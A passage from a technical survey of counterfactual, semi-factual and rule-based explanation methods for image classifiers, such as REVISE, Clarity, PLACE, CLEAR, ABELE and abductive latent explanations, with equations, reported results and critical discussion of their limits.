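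| Person in the query | Sex changed, ordinary classifier | Sex changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired man | 46% | 77% |
| Black-haired woman | 2% | 0.5% |
| Blond man | 14% | 15% |
| Blond woman | 5% | 50% |
| All | 17% | 43% |

Most of the pattern fits the bias. If all the blond people in a classifier's training data were women, it can classify a black-haired man as blond once he looks like a woman. A black-haired woman already looks like a woman, so the same change isn't available for her. Both searches used the same VAE, so the VAE alone cannot explain the gap between 17% and 43%. It may well explain part of the 17%, because most blond people in CelebA are women and the VAE learned to generate faces from the same photographs. The comparison therefore shows which classifier is more biased, but not how biased either one is.

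### Semi-factuals on the way to a guide

REVISE passes through semi-factuals on its way to the counterfactual. If the first generated image has the query's class, so does every later one until the class changes, and the last image before the change lies close to the decision boundary. *Generating Counterfactual Images* (Zhao, Leake and colleagues, 2022) also follows a path through latent space to find both kinds of example, but fixes the path's direction in advance.

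Their method is built on a class-to-class variational autoencoder (C2C-VAE), which consists of two autoencoders. The first is an ordinary VAE with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $G$. The second learns from pairs of images in different classes by compressing and reconstructing the difference between their latent vectors. Once trained, it can generate new differences typical of a pair of classes, such as the digits 3 and 5.

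To explain why a digit is a 3 and not a 5, the method generates several such differences, subtracts each one from the latent vector of the query and decodes the results. The drawing whose pixels are closest to the query becomes the guide, with latent vector $u_g$. The method then moves along a straight line from the query to the guide:

$$x_\alpha=G\big((1-\alpha)\,E(x)+\alpha\,u_g\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

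Suppose the classifier labels the drawings as 3 up to $\alpha=0.55$ and as 5 from $\alpha=0.60$ onwards. The drawing at 0.55 is then a semi-factual and the one at 0.60 a counterfactual, and the boundary lies between them. This assumes that the label changes only once along the line. For their illustrations, Zhao and colleagues used the midpoint. They also tried the average image of the target class as the guide, but the generated guide better preserved traits unrelated to the class, such as the width of the digit.

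On handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, the method took 0.11 seconds per image, while PIECE, Kenny and Keane's method, took 26 seconds. Both produced counterfactuals about equally similar to the query, with scores of 0.735 and 0.742 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Much of that speed comes from choosing the direction without the classifier. If two classifiers both label the query as a 3, one relying on the top stroke and the other on the bottom one, the same guide produces the same series of drawings for both. Only the point at which the label changes can differ. The drawings therefore show how 3s typically differ from 5s, and the classifier determines only the value of $\alpha$ at the boundary. In REVISE, by contrast, the classifier's gradient influences every step.

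### What is missing, and what is enough

*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead restricts the kind of change. It explains each classification with a pair of examples. A pertinent negative is something absent from the image whose addition would change the class. A pertinent positive is a part of the image that is enough on its own for the classifier to assign the same class.

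An earlier version of the method handled only greyscale images such as digits, where adding something means brightening dark pixels. That definition fails for colour photographs. For example, brightening a dark object on a white background makes the object disappear. Luss and colleagues therefore define addition through attributes, each with a function $g_i$ that returns a high value if the attribute is present. For faces, they trained 11 small classifiers for attributes such as lipstick, bangs and high cheekbones. Their photographs of skin lesions had no attribute labels, so they used ten latent features of a VAE trained to keep its features independent. These features correspond to properties such as size, roundness and darkness.

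To find a pertinent negative, the method minimises

$$\begin{aligned}&\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x)-g_i(G(u)),\,0\}+\beta\sum_i|g_i(G(u))|\\&-c\,\min\Big\{\max_{k\ne y}f_k(G(u))-f_y(G(u)),\,\kappa\Big\}\\&+\eta\,\|x-G(u)\|^2+\nu\,\|E(x)-u\|^2\end{aligned}$$

The first term penalises removing attributes the query already has, and the second limits how many are added. The third rewards raising another class's score above that of the query's class $y$, up to a margin of $\kappa$. The last two terms keep the result close to the query in both pixel space and latent space.

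The resulting counterfactual should only add features to the image. For example, the classifier labels one lesion a melanoma but would call it a nevus, an ordinary mole, if it were rounder. The search is penalized for removing features but sometimes does so anyway. In one example, it changed an image of a woman into one of a man partly by removing her bangs.

Finding pertinent positives does not require a generator. The method divides the query into 200 patches and looks for the fewest that keep the class when the rest of the image is blank. The result is an extreme semi-factual, because the classifier would still predict a smiling young man even if almost everything else were missing. It is valid but hardly plausible, since no real photograph looks like a few patches on a blank background. On faces, the method kept 11 patches on average and always preserved the class, which is guaranteed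 because it keeps adding patches until the class returns. The patches chosen by LIME and Grad-CAM, two common methods for highlighting important regions, preserved the class for only 57% and 33% of the faces, although both used more patches.

Luss and colleagues tested the explanations on 200 information technology workers, in two surveys of 100. In each of 24 trials, participants saw a face with the classifier's answer and one explanation, and rated the explanation's usefulness on a five-point scale. They then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added. In the first survey, pertinent negatives and positives shown together scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM and LIME. The difference from Grad-CAM was unlikely to be chance for either the first explanation (p = 0.0018) or the second (p = 0.0006). In the second survey, participants saw pertinent negatives and positives separately.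 Most of the advantage came from the pertinent negatives, while pertinent positives scored about the same as Grad-CAM.

Part of that advantage may come from the text shown with a pertinent negative, which named the change, such as added makeup. Users of the other methods had to work out what the highlighted patches meant. The study also measured only how useful people found the explanations. Luss and colleagues chose not to ask participants to predict the classifier's answers because they expected that task to favour methods that show more of the image.

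The method is also limited to naming changes in attributes that someone chose in advance. Glasses are not among the 11 attributes for faces. If the classifier relied on glasses, the explanation would have to describe the change in terms of cheekbones, makeup or hair.

### A classifier that reads latent vectors

A search through a VAE's latent space can fail badly, even on handwritten digits. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) used REVISE to turn a 5 into a 1. The resulting symbol resembled no digit, although the classifier labelled it a 1 with at least 99% confidence. Averaging the loss over 50 classifiers barely improved the result.

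To find out why, they drew a straight line in latent space between two digits of different classes and plotted the predicted probability of the second class along it. They did this for 50 classifiers trained on images and 50 trained directly on latent vectors. For the image classifiers, the probability stayed almost constant near 0, jumped, and then stayed almost constant near 1. For the latent classifiers, it rose smoothly and stayed between these extremes for as long as the digit was ambiguous.

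Theobald and colleagues attribute the jump to the lack of data between classes. Hardly any training image lies halfway between a 5 and a 1, so an image classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in that gap and make it very steep. The VAE makes the boundary steeper still by compressing the gap, because it uses most of its latent space for images that do occur. As a result, the gradient gives REVISE little guidance on the flat parts of the curve. Once the search reaches the jump, the probability rises abruptly to 99% and the search stops, even if the drawing does not look like the new class yet.

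Their method, Clarity, therefore trains $M$ classifiers $C_1,\dots,C_M$ on latent vectors and minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(C_m(u'),y'\big)+\lambda\,\|u'-u\|_1$$

The decoder turns only the final vector into an image. In a shorter version of the paper, Theobald and colleagues report 98% accuracy on digits, compared with 99% for a classifier trained on images. They also report that their search is about ten times as fast as REVISE. When both methods changed the hair colour in images of celebrities, REVISE with an ensemble more often also changed the person's sex or added makeup.

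However, the clearer pictures do not explain the original image classifier, because Clarity replaces it with its own ensemble and explains that instead. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot inspect an existing classifier. The ensemble is a latent-feature classifier like the linear probe or, together with the encoder, a different kind of image classifier. The steep curve may accurately show that the original classifier switches from 5 to 1 on drawings that look like neither. Someone deciding whether to trust that classifier would want to know this, and Clarity's smooth transition between digits would hide it.

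Even for Clarity's own ensemble, the explanation is exact only for the vector $u'$. The finished drawing may fall on the other side of the boundary from $u'$, as can happen with edits in a classifier's feature space, and Clarity's algorithm does not check for this.

### Keeping to likely vectors

Three methods from 2026 keep the image classifier and repair the search instead. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, add a term for how likely a latent vector is in the target class. Their method, PLACE, minimises

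$$\begin{aligned}&\lambda_1\max\{0.5+\epsilon-p(y'\mid G(u')),\,0\}+\lambda_2\|u'-u\|\\&-\lambda_3\log p_\phi(u'\mid y')+\lambda_4\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,G(u'))\end{aligned}$$

The first term drops to zero once the classifier gives the target class a probability slightly above 50% (55% for faces), so raising the probability further, to 99% for example, does not reduce the term. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing the features a network computes for them.

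The density $p_\phi$ comes from a normalizing flow, an invertible network $\phi$ that turns complicated data into samples from a simple distribution $p_0$, such as a bell curve. Because $\phi$ is invertible, the density of any vector can be calculated exactly:

$$\log p_\phi(u)=\log p_0(\phi(u))+\log\left|\det J_\phi(u)\right|$$

The second part corrects for how much $\phi$ stretches or squeezes the space around $u$. PLACE's flow also depends on the class, so it can estimate how typical a vector is of smiling faces in particular.

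On digits, this worked as intended. The average log density was −120.7, compared with −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE, though the change was somewhat larger. On CelebA, where each method had to add or remove a smile, the results were less clear. All three methods always changed the class but differed on the other measures. FID, in the last column, compares generated images as a group with real ones.

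| Method | Log density (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1,909 | 0.95 | 443 |
| Clarity | −2,210 | 0.24 | 105 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 0.21 | 124 |

REVISE produced by far the worst pictures, although its vectors had the highest density. A likely vector therefore does not guarantee a realistic picture, at least with this flow and this decoder. Lenkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless use density to measure plausibility. In their timings, Clarity took more than twice as long as REVISE on faces and about 70 times as long on digits, which contradicts the claim that Clarity is faster. Some of the difference may be the time needed to train the ensemble.

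### Measuring distance with a robust network

Zaher and colleagues change the measure of distance. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, compares images by the features of a second classifier, which adversarial training has made robust. Distances between such features match what people see better than distances between pixels do. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given measure of distance, and the method looks for a whole path of latent vectors $u_0,\dots,u_T$ that keeps this quantity small:

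$$\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}w_k\,\big\|h_k(G(u_{i+1}))-h_k(G(u_i))\big\|^2$$

Here $h_k$ stands for the features in layer $k$ of the robust network, and $w_k$ adjusts for the size of the layer. Squaring the differences favours many small steps over one large step, since ten steps of length 1 add up to 10, whereas a single step of length 10 counts as 100.

The search has two phases. In the first, the path runs from the query to a real image of the target class, for example from a cat to a dog, and only the points in between can move. In the second, the far end can move too, and the method adds a classification loss whose weight gradually increases. It periodically searches the path for points already classified as the target class, makes the one closest to the query the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points. The dog therefore becomes more and more like the original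 cat while the classifier still labels it a dog.

Starting from a real dog matters because the new distance does not exclude adversarial examples by itself. An invisible change barely affects the robust features, so an adversarial image next to the query would also be very close by this measure. REVISE starts at the query and accepts the first change of class it finds, which may well be adversarial. A search that starts from a real dog approaches the boundary from the side where the pictures look like dogs.

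On photographs of animal faces, Zaher and colleagues compared their method with REVISE and with RSGD-C, an older method that measures distance using the explained classifier's own features:

| Method | Class changed | FID | FID with a robust network | Pixel distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
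| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1.14 | 0.31 |

Lower is better in the last four columns. REVISE stayed closest to the query in pixels but was furthest away in robust features, which confirms that pixel distance is a poor guide. The method's largest gains are on measures that rely on robust networks. Zaher and colleagues measured distance with a different robust network from the one that guided the search, but both were trained in a similar way, so these measures probably favour the method somewhat. The ordinary FID also improved, and it is less open to that objection.

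The robust network helps determine what the counterfactual looks like, although it plays no part in the decision being explained. Researchers disagree about whether using an outside model in this way makes an explanation less faithful.

### When the classifier and the generator disagree

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that, during the search, the classifier pushes the latent vector towards the target class while the generator pushes it towards a realistic image, and the two pushes may partly cancel out.

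Their generator uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It learns a velocity $v$ that, at every stage, points from a noisy latent vector towards a clean one. CLEAR mixes the latent vector of the query with noise in proportions of 60 to 40 and removes the noise in 20 steps. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, runs the classifier on it and calculates the direction $c$ that would make the target class more likely. It then splits $c$ into a part that runs parallel to $v$ and a part at right angles to it:

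$$c_\parallel=\frac{c\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,\qquad c_\perp=c-c_\parallel,\qquad \hat c=c_\perp+(1-\beta)\,c_\parallel$$

If $c$ does not oppose $v$, $\beta=0$ and CLEAR leaves the classifier's push unchanged. If $c$ does oppose $v$, $\beta$ is $-2\cos(c,v)$, up to a maximum of 1. At an angle of 96 degrees, CLEAR keeps about 80% of the opposing part, and from 120 degrees onwards it keeps none. It also caps the magnitude of the classifier's push at that of the generator's velocity.

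In the experiments, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part, so the correction is usually mild. It still made a clear difference when the task was to add or remove a smile:

| Treatment of the opposing part | FID | Class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 4.47 | 99.7% |
| Remove all of it | 3.66 | 95.6% |
| Reduce it in proportion to the conflict (CLEAR) | 2.18 | 99.6% |

The other half of the method limits the changes made by the autoencoder, which slightly alters the whole picture whenever it encodes and decodes it. CLEAR uses Grad-CAM to find the pixels that matter most for the target class (the top 5% for smiles and the top 30% for ImageNet photographs), keeps the largest connected region and adds a margin. It updates this region at every step and applies the classifier's push only inside it. At the end, it copies the pixels outside the region from the query. Without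 this copying, the mean squared error outside the region was 0.011, and FID rose to 3.52. Copying makes the error zero by construction, which, as Zeng and colleagues note, does not prove that the region was the right one.

For smiles, CLEAR had an FID of 2.18, better than the 2.51 of MaskDiME, the strongest competitor that edits pixels, and it ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. Two other methods that work in latent space scored 7.56 and 13.6. On ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, CLEAR's FID of 24.3 was the best of the latent methods but much worse than the 8.0 of RCSB, which edits pixels.

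The restriction to one connected region also limits what the explanation can show. If a classifier recognises smiles by the mouth and by wrinkles around the eyes, a small region may include only the mouth. The counterfactual could still be valid, since changing the mouth may be enough to change the prediction, but it would not show that the eyes matter too.

### Where the search breaks down

All of these methods except CLEAR show the viewer a picture that comes entirely from a decoder, and a decoder rarely reproduces the query exactly. The visible difference between the query and the result therefore has two parts:

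$$G(u')-x=\underbrace{G(u')-G(u_0)}_{\text{the edit}}+\underbrace{G(u_0)-x}_{\text{the reconstruction error}}$$

A counterfactual differs from the query because of both reconstruction error and the edit, but only the edit relates to the classifier's decision. A viewer comparing the two images may mistake a freckle lost in reconstruction for a reason behind the decision. REVISE also measures distance from the query itself, so some of its steps may improve the reconstruction in ways unrelated to the class. Joshi and colleagues show the reconstruction beside the original, so readers can tell reconstruction errors from edits. They chose their examples partly by how confidently the classifier labelled the reconstruction, so results might look worse for faces that are reconstructed less well.

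The error tends to be larger with a GAN, which has no encoder. Users must either train one or search for a vector that reproduces the query, a step called inversion. Zhao and colleagues measured how inversion affects PIECE. With accurate vectors calculated in advance, PIECE took 26 seconds per image, and its results had a similarity of 0.74 to the query. When it had to find the vectors by ordinary gradient descent, the time rose to 126 seconds and the similarity fell to 0.56. Better inversion methods exist, so the gradient descent figures are closer to a worst case.

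Reconstruction errors are a particular problem for semi-factuals. A poor reconstruction increases the measured distance from the query, which counts against a counterfactual but makes a semi-factual look better, even if the search has hardly changed anything. Measuring the distance from the reconstruction $G(u_0)$ instead of $x$ would avoid this. Running the classifier on $G(u_0)$ before the search begins would also show whether the decoder has already changed the predicted class. If it has, the rest of the path explains nothing about the query.

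The generator cannot produce some image changes. For example, a classifier of chest X-rays may rely on a small stamp that one hospital puts in the corner of its images. A VAE with few latent dimensions may blur the stamp away, and a GAN trained on images from other hospitals will not have learned to produce it. In either case, the search cannot find an X-ray in which only the stamp is different, so it will change the lungs instead or fail. Counterfactuals that show no change to the stamp are therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

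In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) prefer pretrained GANs because autoencoders tend to lose detail in complex images. Their method accepts a GAN trained on different data from the classifier. This saves a lot of work (Zaher and colleagues needed about 140 hours on a high-end processor to train each of their GANs), but it raises the chance that the GAN cannot generate something the classifier relies on.

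Generators also change attributes together, as in the earlier example of blond hair and apparent sex. Alipour and colleagues train a small network to shift a latent vector so that one attribute of a face changes, and they observe that others often change with it. They regard this as a strength because attributes are correlated in real faces too. This is a fair argument that the images are plausible, but the joint changes can distort the method's scores. One score, the probability of necessity, estimates how often a positive classification would become negative if an attribute had been different. If making a face older also turns its hair grey, the score for age includes the effect of the hair, so a classifier that uses only hair colour will appear to depend on age.

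Newer methods change fewer attributes at once. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, adding or removing a smile changed 7.4 facial attributes on average with DiVE, an older method, and 1.3 with CLEAR. A mask, which limits the edit to one region of the image, cannot prevent many of the remaining unwanted changes. It can keep the hair the same when a smile is added, but it cannot keep lipstick from being added too, because the smile and the lipstick are both on the mouth.

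## Learning rules over latent features

Searching a generative latent space yields individual images, and viewers have to work out for themselves how each one differs from the query. A rule covers many cases and gives a threshold for each feature it uses. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which extracts such rules from any classifier of tabular data. A later method, ABELE, applies the same procedure to latent vectors.

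### A decision tree around one case

LORE treats the classifier as a black box that it can query without limit. It assumes that the decision boundary, however complicated overall, is simple near the input being explained. A small decision tree, which assigns a class by testing one feature at a time, can then imitate the classifier there.

The tree needs training cases near the query, so LORE makes them with a genetic algorithm. It starts from copies of the query, swaps feature values between candidates, replaces some values at random and keeps the fittest candidates, for ten generations. For neighbours in the query's class, the fitness of a candidate $x'$ is

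$$\mathbf{1}[f(x')=f(x)]+\big(1-d(x,x')\big)-\mathbf{1}[x'=x]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. The last term penalises exact copies of the query. A second run rewards candidates in the other class instead. Both runs favour candidates close to the query, so the neighbours from the other class gather just beyond the boundary, where data is most useful for fitting the tree.

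LORE then trains the tree on the neighbours, labelled with the black box's predictions. The rule is the path that the query follows through the tree. The counterfactual rules are the paths to another class with the fewest conditions that the query doesn't meet. In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that the bank refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Under the two counterfactual rules, the applicant would get the loan with either an income above 900 or a different job. LORE discards two other paths because each would require two changes.

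The tree's fidelity is how well it imitates the black box. On a dataset of German loan applicants, Guidotti and colleagues measured an average fidelity of 0.988 on the generated neighbours, where 1 is perfect agreement. The hit rate, which is how often the tree agreed with the black box about the query itself, was only 0.925. For about one applicant in thirteen, the tree therefore predicted a different decision from the black box's, which it was meant to explain.

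*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) argues that LORE's rules are overcomplicated because a decision tree picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. LORE also occasionally returned no counterfactual rule in the experiments of *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024).

### The same tree in latent space

A rule about pixels would be useless for the same reasons that the other tabular methods fail on images. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, therefore run LORE on the latent vectors of an adversarial autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder has a third network, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from random draws from a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable, so its vectors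 come to follow that distribution. Their method, ABELE, later uses the discriminator to check whether a new vector is plausible.

To explain the classification of an image $x$, ABELE goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns $x$ into a latent vector $u$ with a handful of features.
2. A genetic algorithm generates neighbours of $u$, some for each side of the decision boundary.
3. The discriminator scores each neighbour from 0 to 1, and ABELE accepts only those that pass a threshold, normally 0.5.
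4. The decoder draws the accepted neighbours, and the black box classifies the drawings.
5. ABELE trains a decision tree that predicts these classes from the latent vectors, and reads off the rule and the counterfactual rules as LORE does.
6. It generates new random vectors, keeps those that satisfy a rule and pass the discriminator, and decodes them. Vectors that satisfy the query's rule become exemplars, and those that satisfy a counterfactual rule become counter-exemplars.

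Suppose the query is a handwritten 9 with the latent vector (0.1, 0.3), and the tree has four leaves:

| Conditions | Class | Conditions the query breaks | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1\le 0.5$ and $u_2\le 1.0$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_1\le 0.5$ and $u_2>1.0$ | 7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $u_1>0.5$ and $u_2\le 0.6$ | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $u_1>0.5$ and $u_2>0.6$ | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first row gives the rule that the digit is a 9 because $u_1$ is at most 0.5 and $u_2$ is at most 1.0. The second row gives the counterfactual rule that the digit would be a 7 if $u_2$ were above 1.0. ABELE ignores the path to 4 because it requires two changes, although the nearest 4 is closer to the query than the nearest 7. Counting changes works less well for latent features than for loan data, since changing two latent features slightly may alter the image less than changing one a lot.

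An exemplar resembles a semi-factual because it is a different image in the query's class, but nothing in ABELE pushes it far from the query. The vector (0.1, 0.2) satisfies the rule and would produce almost the same 9. The vector (0.1, 0.95) would be a much better semi-factual, because only one feature has changed and it has almost reached the boundary with 7. ABELE may generate such a vector by chance. One of its published exemplars is a 9 that looks very much like a 4, but the black box still classifies it as a 9 because the top of the loop is closed.

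The rule contains more semi-factual information than the exemplars do, because its thresholds indicate how far each feature can go. But the rule can also extend too far. In the example, the vector (−40, −40) satisfies it, although the tree has seen no data near that point. Only the discriminator can reject such vectors. Step 6 also checks the new vectors against the tree's rule but doesn't check the drawings against the black box, so an exemplar is valid only if the tree is right about it.

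ABELE also uses the exemplars to make a map of the query, which shows the median difference between the query and the exemplars at each pixel. Guidotti and colleagues interpret areas with little difference as essential to the class and the others as free to vary, such as the loop of a 9, which may be more compact. The exemplars are good evidence that some areas can vary, but not that the rest are essential, because the exemplars may share an area that the classifier ignores. The differences also include the reconstruction error, which was large in Guidotti and colleagues' experiments.

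### What the fidelity score compares

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they explained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. Their autoencoders compressed the images heavily:

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Latent features | Reconstruction error, training images | Reconstruction error, test images |
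|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 8 | 27.4 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16 | 20.3 | 45.1 |

The errors are root mean squares, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If so, a typical error on test images was 12% to 18% of the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10 the error more than doubled from training to test images, so the autoencoder had partly memorised its training photographs.

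The main comparison was with LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the black box's answers on copies of the query with some patches hidden. ABELE had higher fidelity for the random forests on all three datasets. For the neural networks, LIME did slightly better on average, though ABELE's fidelity varied much less from image to image. For ABELE, the score is the share of neighbours $h$ in the set $H$ on which the tree $c$ agrees with the black box $f$:

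$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[c(h)=f(G(h))\big]$$

The query $x$ does not appear in this formula. The black box classifies only the decoded images $G(h)$, so a high score means that the tree predicts how the black box classifies decoded images. If the decoder cannot reproduce the detail that decided the classification of $x$, every decoded image lacks it, and the tree can still reach a fidelity of 1. Details are likely to be lost when each digit is encoded in four numbers and each photograph in sixteen. As with a latent search, it would help to run the black box on the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ first. It would also help to check whether the tree gives $E(x)$ the class that the black box gives $x$, which corresponds to LORE's hit rate.

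Guidotti and colleagues tested the exemplars with a simple classifier, not with people. The classifier assigns each new image the class of the nearest example. With up to four examples, ABELE's exemplars worked better than real images chosen by two standard methods, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. This shows that a few exemplars can represent their classes well, which is evidence that they are plausible. However, a decoder that draws typical digits would do well on this test regardless of what the black box had learned.

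### Exemplars for skin lesions

In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to a harder problem. Their ResNet classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including melanoma and harmless moles. Its accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, was 83.8% on images held back from the training collection but only 48.8% on the official test set. The researchers suggest the drop may be due to lesions in the test set that belong to none of the eight classes.

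An ordinary adversarial autoencoder failed on these photographs because it kept producing the same few images. Metta and colleagues trained theirs in stages, starting with 7 by 7 pixel images and doubling the size up to 224 by 224. With 256 latent features, the reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. The explanations are therefore likely to be worst for rare lesions, which may be the ones doctors most need explained.

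For one mole, the rule had six conditions, including that feature 7 is above −1.01 and feature 99 is at most 0.07. The counterfactual rule had only one condition. If feature 7 were at most −1.01, the lesion would be classified as a basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Metta and colleagues say that these rules give a person no accessible information, so their interface shows only images. The class counts for that neighbourhood add up to 100, and if the tree was trained on only 100 vectors with 256 features each, many other rules would probably have fitted them equally well.

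In *Interpretable Latent Space to Enable Counterfactual Explanations*, Bodria, Guidotti and colleagues keep latent features readable by making each one a weighted sum of the input columns, so they can trace a change in latent space back to those columns. For an image, however, the columns are just pixels. The method also trains its own classifier instead of explaining an existing one.

*Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that tested the skin-lesion explanations on 156 people, 27% of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. In each of ten questions, participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They were right 82% of the time on average, with 91% for those who specialised in medicine or dermatology and 79% for those without specialist knowledge. Guessing would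 have given 50%, but nobody did the task without the explanations, so the survey does not show how much the explanations helped. Participants may also have simply picked the class whose images looked most like the lesion.

In the next two parts, participants saw another lesion with the classifier's diagnosis and rated their confidence in the diagnosis before and after seeing the explanation. Average confidence rose from 67.7% to 77.1%. In the sixth question, Metta and colleagues deliberately showed a wrong diagnosis, supported by misleading exemplars and counter-exemplars. Confidence before the explanation was 53.1%, the lowest for any question. It then rose by 22%, the largest increase in the survey, which is a bad result for anyone relying on the explanations to catch errors. Metta and colleagues suggest that consistent wrong advice restores trust lost after a first wrong suggestion.

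Medical experts did become more cautious. Their confidence averaged 78% over the first five questions, 56% on the sixth and 64% over the last four. Overall, participants found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. Metta and colleagues suspect the number of classes explains this. With two classes, an example of the other class is about as informative as one of the same class, but with eight, it rules out only one of seven alternatives.

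The study also tested ABELE's maps on 200 real photographs. Removing the pixels marked as most important lowered the classifier's score faster with ABELE's maps than with those from LIME or LORE. Unlike the fidelity score, this test uses the original image and the real classifier, though a photograph with missing pixels is not a very realistic input.

### Conditions that guarantee the class

ABELE's rules describe a tree that imitates the classifier, so they can be wrong about the classifier itself. Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, derive conditions from the network's own calculations instead. An abductive latent explanation is a set of conditions $\phi$ on latent features that the query $x$ satisfies and that are sufficient for its class $y$:

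$$\text{for every image } x':\quad \phi\big(F(x'),F(x)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=y$$

The method applies to prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, latent vectors taken from training images. The encoder $F$ produces one vector for each region of the image. For each prototype, the network records the highest similarity to any region, called the activation, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores. Soria and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of penguin (the names of the prototypes are only for the reader):

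| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 47 and the royal penguin 115, so the network chooses the royal penguin. ProtoPNet, the original prototype network, explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. If it shows only one, the explanation is that the bird has a royal beak. But the royal beak alone is not sufficient for this decision. Another image could have the same activation of 8 for the royal beak, along with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, and the emperor would then win by 137 to 115.

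To find a sufficient set, the method adds prototypes in order of activation and checks the worst case each time. Adding the neck patch fixes its activation at 3 and limits the three remaining activations to between 0 and 3, because they were lower in the query. The worst case for the royal penguin is 3 for the emperor beak and the black back and 0 for the yellow crests. The royal penguin still scores higher, 95 to 81, so these two prototypes guarantee the class. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but the explanation must include it because its activation limits the remaining three.

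Soria and colleagues also use distances between prototypes to limit how near or far a region's vector can be from a prototype. If the vector is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 5 from the neck patch, the vector's distance from the neck patch must be between 4 and 6. Their algorithm collects such facts until the class is certain, then removes any it doesn't need to keep the class certain.

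Explanations for real networks need far more conditions than the penguin example. For a network that recognises 200 species of birds, the first method needed 239 prototypes on average, with 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. The second needed all 98,000 combinations of region and prototype for the misclassified birds. In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria and colleagues found that the ten prototypes with the highest activations were never enough to explain the predictions of another bird network. They acknowledge that nobody can understand explanations this long, and conclude that prototype networks are less interpretable than their designers had claimed.

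The guarantee holds for the real network without exception, but it applies to features rather than appearance, so an adversarial image that looks identical to the query may fall outside the conditions. The workshop paper explicitly assumes that the encoder represents the image properly, but the method does not check this. The guarantee also does not mean that the class is correct, or that an image outside the conditions would get a different class.

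A semi-factual is a single example, whereas an abductive explanation covers a whole region of feature space. Mark's semi-factual concerns only his own application, with the amount raised to $65,000. An abductive explanation would guarantee, for example, that anyone with a credit score of 550 who asks for $65,000 or less gets the loan, whatever their age. One example cannot support that claim, because the bank might refuse an older applicant who asks for $40,000.

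The region can still contain very few images besides the query, because the first method requires the listed activations to match the query's exactly, and another photograph is very unlikely to match on 239 of them. This is stricter than necessary for the penguin, whose class would stay the same if the activation of the royal beak fell from 8 to 6.7 with the other limits unchanged. ABELE's rules, by contrast, allow wide ranges of values but guarantee nothing about the classifier.

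## Replacing unusual feature values with expected ones

Soria and colleagues' abductive explanations fix the classifier's features to find what guarantees the class. PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations), the method Kenny and Keane used to open the loop of the 9, edits those features instead. It finds values in the query's feature vector that would be rare in another class and replaces them with values that are normal for that class. Replacing all of them gives a counterfactual, and stopping before the class changes gives a semi-factual.

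### Which values count as exceptional

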